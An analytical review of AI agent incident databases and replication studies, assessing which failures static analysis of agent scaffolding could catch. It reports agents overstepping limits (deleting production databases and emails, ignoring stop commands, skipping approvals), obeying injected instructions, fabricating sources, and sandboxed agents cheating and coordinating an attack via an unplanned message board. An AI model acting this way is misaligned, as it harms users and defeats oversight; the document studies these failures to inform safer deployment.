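The human-agent collection covers a much wider range of systems. In 453 of its 695 incidents, a person took part in each step, and many of these involve voice assistants or companion chatbots. The collection relies heavily on English-language journalism, which tends to cover severe outcomes and consumer products. To estimate what their search had missed, Wang, Zhu and colleagues checked 280 records that it had passed over and found that 23 belonged in the collection. At that rate, the two databases hold about 230 relevant incidents that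 the collection lacks.

All three depend on people or models to label each case. One curator labeled the registry, and a second reviewer checked those labels, which is weaker than labeling the cases independently. The people who compiled the registry work for a company that sells agent-security products. Two language models labeled the ROGUE-AI cases, and a third settled their disagreements. When that third model labeled the 72 harmful incidents again without seeing the earlier labels, it chose the same root cause for 55.

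Missing detail in the incident records is the biggest obstacle to judging what static analysis could have prevented. The registry's field for the tools an agent could use is marked "unknown" in all 487 records. In 390 records, the sources don't describe how any safeguard performed. An analyst can't tell from such a record whether the agent had excess permissions or lacked an approval gate.

### Which root causes an analyst could see

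ROGUE-AI's root causes are more useful here because each has a written definition. The last column below shows only whether an analyst could have seen the fault in the scaffolding. It is an editorial judgment based on those definitions, not a result of the study.

| Root cause | Incidents | With harm in actual use | Visible in the scaffolding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted instruction: the agent obeys text from an outsider | 82 | 2 | Visible: the route from the text to a dangerous tool |
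| Unchecked authority: nothing confirms or limits a high-impact action | 27 | 21 | Visible: the missing gate, limit or narrower credential |
| Goal overreach: the agent leaves its scope to reach its goal | 27 | 10 | Partly visible: the ways out, but not the decision to take one |
| Wrong target: the agent acts on the wrong database, file, person or amount | 25 | 23 | Mostly not visible: only that the wrong target is within reach |
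| Untrusted component: a tool or package is malicious or changes after approval | 21 | not given | Partly visible: a missing version or hash, but not always the malicious behavior |
| Instruction disregard: the agent breaks an explicit rule | 8 | 7 | Mostly not visible: only that no code enforces the rule |
| Fabrication: the agent invents facts and someone relies on them | 6 | not given | Mostly not visible |
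| Failure escalation: the agent's response to an error does the harm | 2 | not given | Partly visible: the error handling, but not what the agent improvises |
| Manipulation: someone talks the agent into it | 1 | not given | Partly visible: the tools that a conversation can trigger |

By this reading, the fault was visible in 109 of the 199 incidents (55%) and mostly not visible in 39 (20%). Among the 72 incidents that did harm in actual use, it was visible in only 23 (32%) and mostly not visible in at least 30 (42%). Most of the difference comes from untrusted instructions, which researchers often demonstrate but which account for only two of the 72 harmful incidents.

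These figures probably understate what an analyst could have found. When a report named several causes, the labelers chose the one closest to the agent's decision, and they used "unchecked authority" only when no other cause fit. An incident in which an agent deletes the wrong database with an overly powerful credential therefore counts as "wrong target", even though an analyst could have reported the credential.

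**Unchecked authority** is easy to see because it is defined in nearly the same way as a missing safeguard. In one of ROGUE-AI's examples, programming agents used permission they already had to publish internal screenshots in public code repositories under employees' accounts.

Wang, Zhu and colleagues describe an outage at Amazon's cloud service in which the company's programming agent, Kiro, inherited an engineer's elevated access, skipped a second person's approval and took a service offline in mainland China for about 13 hours. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls, according to a press report that Wang, Alam and colleagues cite. Both accounts point to permissions that someone could have examined beforehand.

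An analyst can still miss unchecked authority if nobody has listed the action as high-impact. Publishing a screenshot, for example, may not have seemed dangerous enough to list.

**Wrong targets** mostly escape detection because the right and wrong actions use the same tool and the same permission. In one incident, a trading agent meant to send 4 units of a cryptocurrency but transferred tokens worth hundreds of thousands of dollars. The code shows that the transfer tool accepts an amount, but not which amount the model will supply. An analyzer that treats every amount as possible would flag every agent with such a tool.

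The fault may also lie in data that someone analyzing the code would not read. In another incident, a user had moved documents to online storage, which left empty placeholder files on the computer. The agent copied the placeholders, then deleted the folder they came from. ROGUE-AI rebuilt this case and ran it in two commercial programming agents, Codex CLI and Claude Code, with approval prompts switched off. Both destroyed the files in all three attempts. Each command was valid, and the placeholders passed the user's check.

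A developer can turn some of these errors into visible faults by separating the targets. If the agent's credential opens only the test database, the model can't change the live one by mistake, and an analyst can confirm this by reading the permissions. A cap on transfers or a way to restore deleted files also limits the damage. None of this helps if the agent needs access to both the right and wrong targets, as with the two customers named Smith.

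Scaffolding analysis misses most **disregarded instructions** because the instruction often exists only in a conversation. A user who types "change nothing today" adds no rule to the scaffolding. An analyst can see a rule in a project file but can't predict whether the model will obey it.

Some cases that look like disobedience do have a cause in the code. The personal assistant OpenClaw was supposed only to suggest which emails to delete. When the conversation grew too long, the software shortened it and lost that instruction, and the agent deleted more than 200 emails. Wang, Zhu and colleagues classify the incident by the agent's failure to stop when told. Its owner repeatedly sent stop commands from her phone, but the agent continued until she reached her computer and ended the process. An analyst could have examined both how the software shortens conversations and whether a stop command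 interrupts work in progress.

### Whether a repair would have stopped the harm

Finding a fault in the code of an agent that caused harm doesn't show that the fault was responsible. To test a reported cause, ROGUE-AI rebuilds each incident offline in two versions that are meant to differ only in that cause, which Wang, Alam and colleagues call the hazard. Several models then attempt the task in both versions, and ordinary code checks whether the harm occurred. The effect of the hazard is

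τ = Pr[h | do(H)] − Pr[h | do(¬H)]

Here h is the harm, do(H) means that the researchers put the hazard in place, and do(¬H) means that they removed it.

In one case from July 2025, a programming agent made by Replit deleted a customer's production database, although the user had repeatedly told it to change nothing without permission. According to the incident report, the cause was that development work and the live site shared a database. In ROGUE-AI's version of the incident, the project's tests rebuild a table in the shared database, so an agent that runs them to check its work deletes 1,206 live records. In the control version, the tests use a temporary database.

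Across five models, agents wiped the records in about half of the sessions with the shared database and in none of the 15 control sessions. An analyst could have found the shared database by reading the project's configuration, and a separate database would have prevented the loss. An incident that looks like disobedience can thus involve a fault that static analysis would catch. But Wang, Alam and colleagues had to reconstruct the details, so the real project may have differed. The model mattered too, since GPT-5.6-luna didn't wipe the records in any of 60 repeated sessions.

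Across all 108 replications, the five main models did harm in 18% to 33% of sessions with the hazard and in at most 1% of control sessions. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did harm in 12% of sessions on the 63 replications where it could be compared. The researchers report reproducing the harm in 89% of the replications, but they count any replication in which even one session went wrong. The five main models reproduced the harm in 57 replications. In another 23, only older or weaker models reproduced it, and in 16 it appeared only after the researchers revised the setup.

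Some control versions make a change that a developer couldn't. For an attack by email, the control replaces the malicious text with harmless text, which a shop can't do to its incoming mail. The runs with added defenses are more informative. The table pools results from the five models. For the last column, the researchers changed the form of the dangerous action, for instance by moving forbidden data to a path that a rule didn't cover.

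| Defense | Sessions with harm | Sessions with harm after the change |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions or labels for the model | 13% | 40% |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowed lists and spending caps | 4% | 28% |
| Tracking where data came from | 0% | 5% |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0% | not tested |

Each defense ran on different incidents, so the rows are only roughly comparable. The simulated user approved only actions that the task required and never got tired, whereas real people approve many dangerous requests. Still, enforcement in code worked better than instructions to the model, which supports treating a rule in a prompt as a missing safeguard.

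Written rules also did little in another experiment, which used the replications each model had failed most often. Harm had occurred in 85% to 98% of those sessions, and repeating the rule in the user's message left the rate at 67% to 80%. The researchers also tried adding a warning after each tool result. The warning named the danger and its consequence, such as "the tests drop the production database", and cut the rate to one session in 40 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and to at most 62% for the other models. A developer can write such a warning only after finding the danger, and analyzing the configuration is one way to find it.

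### What people could see, stop and undo

Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that many failures depend on how someone has deployed an agent, not just on its model. The deployment determines what a person can see, stop and undo. Several of their twelve failure types correspond to faults that an analyst can look for:

| Failure type | Incidents | What an analyst can look for |
|---|---|---|
| Insufficient control | 81 | Limits that code enforces; a way to pause or redirect the agent |
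| No timely intervention | 60 | A gate before the consequential step |
| Overextended authority | 44 | Permissions that outlast the task they were for |
| Failed intervention or handoff | 42 | A stop command that takes effect; an escalation path |
| No effective repair | 42 | Operations that nobody can reverse |

An incident can have more than one type, so these counts overlap. In 54 of the 60 cases without timely intervention, the agent was working largely on its own. A missing gate matters less when a person is involved in every step.

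The two most common types of incident correspond less closely to anything in the code. In 261 incidents, the agent went beyond what the user thought they had asked for, as when OpenAI's Operator bought a dozen eggs for a journalist who wanted to know where to find cheap ones. An analyst could have seen from the code that Operator could spend money without asking, but not that it would misread the request. In 224 incidents, people couldn't tell where information came from, often because a chatbot had invented a source.

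The argument about deployment is plausible, and ROGUE-AI's results are consistent with it. Differences between replications explained 75% of the variation in harm, while differences between models explained only 2%. But the 695 incidents can't prove the argument, because they don't include comparisons of the same model on the same task in different deployments. "Deployment" also includes things outside the scaffolding, such as what the user expects and how closely anyone is watching.

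### A channel that no workflow contained

In July 2026, OpenAI ran cybersecurity evaluations with tens of thousands of agents in sandboxes that were meant to be isolated. The evaluation organization METR investigated, and Wang, Alam and colleagues summarize its account. Agents with an impossible task looked for a way to cheat and found other agents through a shared internal service. One of them opened a message board. About 1,200 agents used it, and 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, with no attacker directing them.

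A workflow graph could not have shown this channel, because nobody had designed any exchange between the agents. A permission graph could have shown it if the analyst had looked beyond each agent's own code and included the shared service and the agents' access to it. The analyst would then have known that the agents could communicate, but not that hundreds of them would cooperate in an attack.

Closing the channel might not have prevented all the harm either. The agents could leave their sandboxes only because OpenAI's infrastructure had weaknesses, and finding those takes ordinary security work.

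ROGUE-AI recreated only the beginning of the incident. Seventy agents worked in separate containers, and half of them lacked a key they needed. When a line in their configuration mentioned a message board, 11 of the 35 agents without a key posted requests for one. When the line mentioned a read-only service instead, none of 70 did, although the board was still running. Even with a written rule against messaging other agents, 39 of 50 agents without a key posted, but that run also included a sentence about scoring, which may have raised the number.

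No agent shared a key in these tests, because none of the agents that had one opened the board. The tests show how little it takes for agents to start using an unplanned channel, but not how a large group comes to act together.

### Failed runs that never became incidents

Incident collections leave out ordinary failures, such as a team of agents writing a program that doesn't work. Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, studied recordings of such failures. With six expert annotators, they examined seven multi-agent frameworks on more than 200 tasks and defined 14 kinds of failure in three categories. The classification is called MAST, which is also the name of the collection of runs that Khan searched for stale generations.

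The shares below come from an early version, as quoted in *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). The percentages have changed between revisions (*Maat*, 2026), so they are only a rough guide. The last two columns are again an editorial judgment and list only some of the 14 kinds as examples.

| Category | Share | An analyst can look for the cause | The cause is mostly in the model's output |
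|---|---|---|---|
| Specification and system design | 42% | Repeated steps; lost conversation history | Disobeying the task or an assigned role |
| Misalignment between agents | 37% | Withheld information, in part | Ignoring another agent's input; not asking for clarification |
| Verification of the result | 21% | No or incomplete verification; stopping too early, in part | Incorrect verification |

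The earlier check for bounds covers repeated steps, and the one for skipped reviews covers missing verification. For withheld information, an analyst can check whether each handoff has required fields, though a model may still fill them with something useless. *Maat* proposes a similar check during the run. Analyzing the scaffolding can't detect incorrect verification, because the review step exists and runs but the model approves a bad result.

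MAST's categories don't correspond neatly to what is in the code. Despite its name, the "system design" category includes agents that ignore a clear specification, so the category's share of failures can't be used to estimate what static analysis would find.

The models are also old, ranging from GPT-4 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and even the newest came out almost two years ago. *Ask Your Advisor* (2026) applied MAST to failed runs of agents that could consult a stronger model, and found that the main failures were ignored input and incorrect verification. Static analysis has no good check for either. Better models and frameworks may have removed some of the simpler failures, but the design of the system also affects which failures appear, since an agent can ignore another's advice only if it receives some.

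A different design can also produce failures that MAST doesn't include. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) points out that MAST comes from systems whose agents share an orchestrator and a workspace. When each agent keeps a private context, some MAST failures don't arise, such as the loss of a shared conversation history, but new ones do, such as a capability that the other agents never discover. An analyst could catch some of the new failures by comparing what each agent offers with what the others can look up.

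### Why loops and wiring faults rarely appear in incident collections

Bug trackers give a very different impression of how agents fail. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) examines 1,196 failures taken from GitHub issues and pull requests. About 63% have no equivalent in MAST. In 65%, the problem arose while the agent was carrying out an action. The most common type was a fault in an external tool or interface, which accounted for 26%. Other trackers contain hundreds of wiring faults, such as those in the 783 reports on which APSIS is based.

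Incident collections contain very few cases of loops or missing connections, and neither is among ROGUE-AI's nine root causes. This may be because developers catch these faults early, because the faults do little damage, or because nobody reports the damage.

When an agent crashes during development, developers report the bug and fix it before any customer sees it. Studies of bug reports reinforce the impression that developers catch these problems early, because they draw largely on problems that someone has noticed and dealt with. Islam and colleagues, for example, used only closed GitHub issues.

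But APSIS and IAL-Scan both found faults that had remained in public code, so early discovery can't be the whole explanation. Some faults are also hard to trigger on purpose. *Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary* (2026) examines bugs in four agent projects that appear only after the model responds in a particular way. A developer could test such an agent many times without seeing the fault.

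**These failures do little damage.** If the shop's agent drops a customer's question, the shop may lose a sale. An endless loop might cost a few hundred dollars before someone notices. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield et al., 2026) compares what different laws and databases count as an incident. Under the EU's AI Act, a "serious incident" must involve death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment, so very few loops would qualify.

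Incident records may omit even a wiring fault that does serious harm. ROGUE-AI includes an event only if the agent took an action that did harm or served an attacker. The email agent's dead end does harm through inaction, so it would be excluded no matter how many customers went without a reply.

Companies have little reason to disclose failures such as an agent wasting money overnight. Aviation and other high-risk fields collect reports of near misses, but Sidhu and colleagues found no widely adopted system of this kind for AI. The AI Incident Database accepts near misses but depends on press reports and public submissions. Companies may also miss some failures. In a study of generative AI cloud services that Sidhu and colleagues cite, people rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the incidents.

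*Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* mentions a catalog of 63 incidents in deployed agents that involved runaway loops, unlimited retries or exhausted budgets. The story of the $47,000 loop shows that such catalogs need careful reading.

No study has measured how much each explanation contributes. The admission rules probably contribute a lot, because they exclude most inexpensive failures and all failures to act, however common they are. The few exceptions also fit the low-cost explanation, since they show that a runaway process can become a public incident if it is expensive enough. The human-agent collection includes a case in which an Australian telecommunications company's automated system kept sending technicians out by mistake, even after staff tried to stop it, allegedly costing millions.

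Neither kind of record can therefore show which faults are most common. Li, Bahsoon and Chen warn that their figures reflect what is visible on GitHub, and Kumar and colleagues say much the same about public disclosures. Incident collections are the better guide to severe harm, and based on them, permissions and approval gates seem to be the first things to check. To find out how often loops and dead ends occur, a company would have to log every run that hits a limit, stops partway or ends in an unhandled error, whether or not anyone complains.
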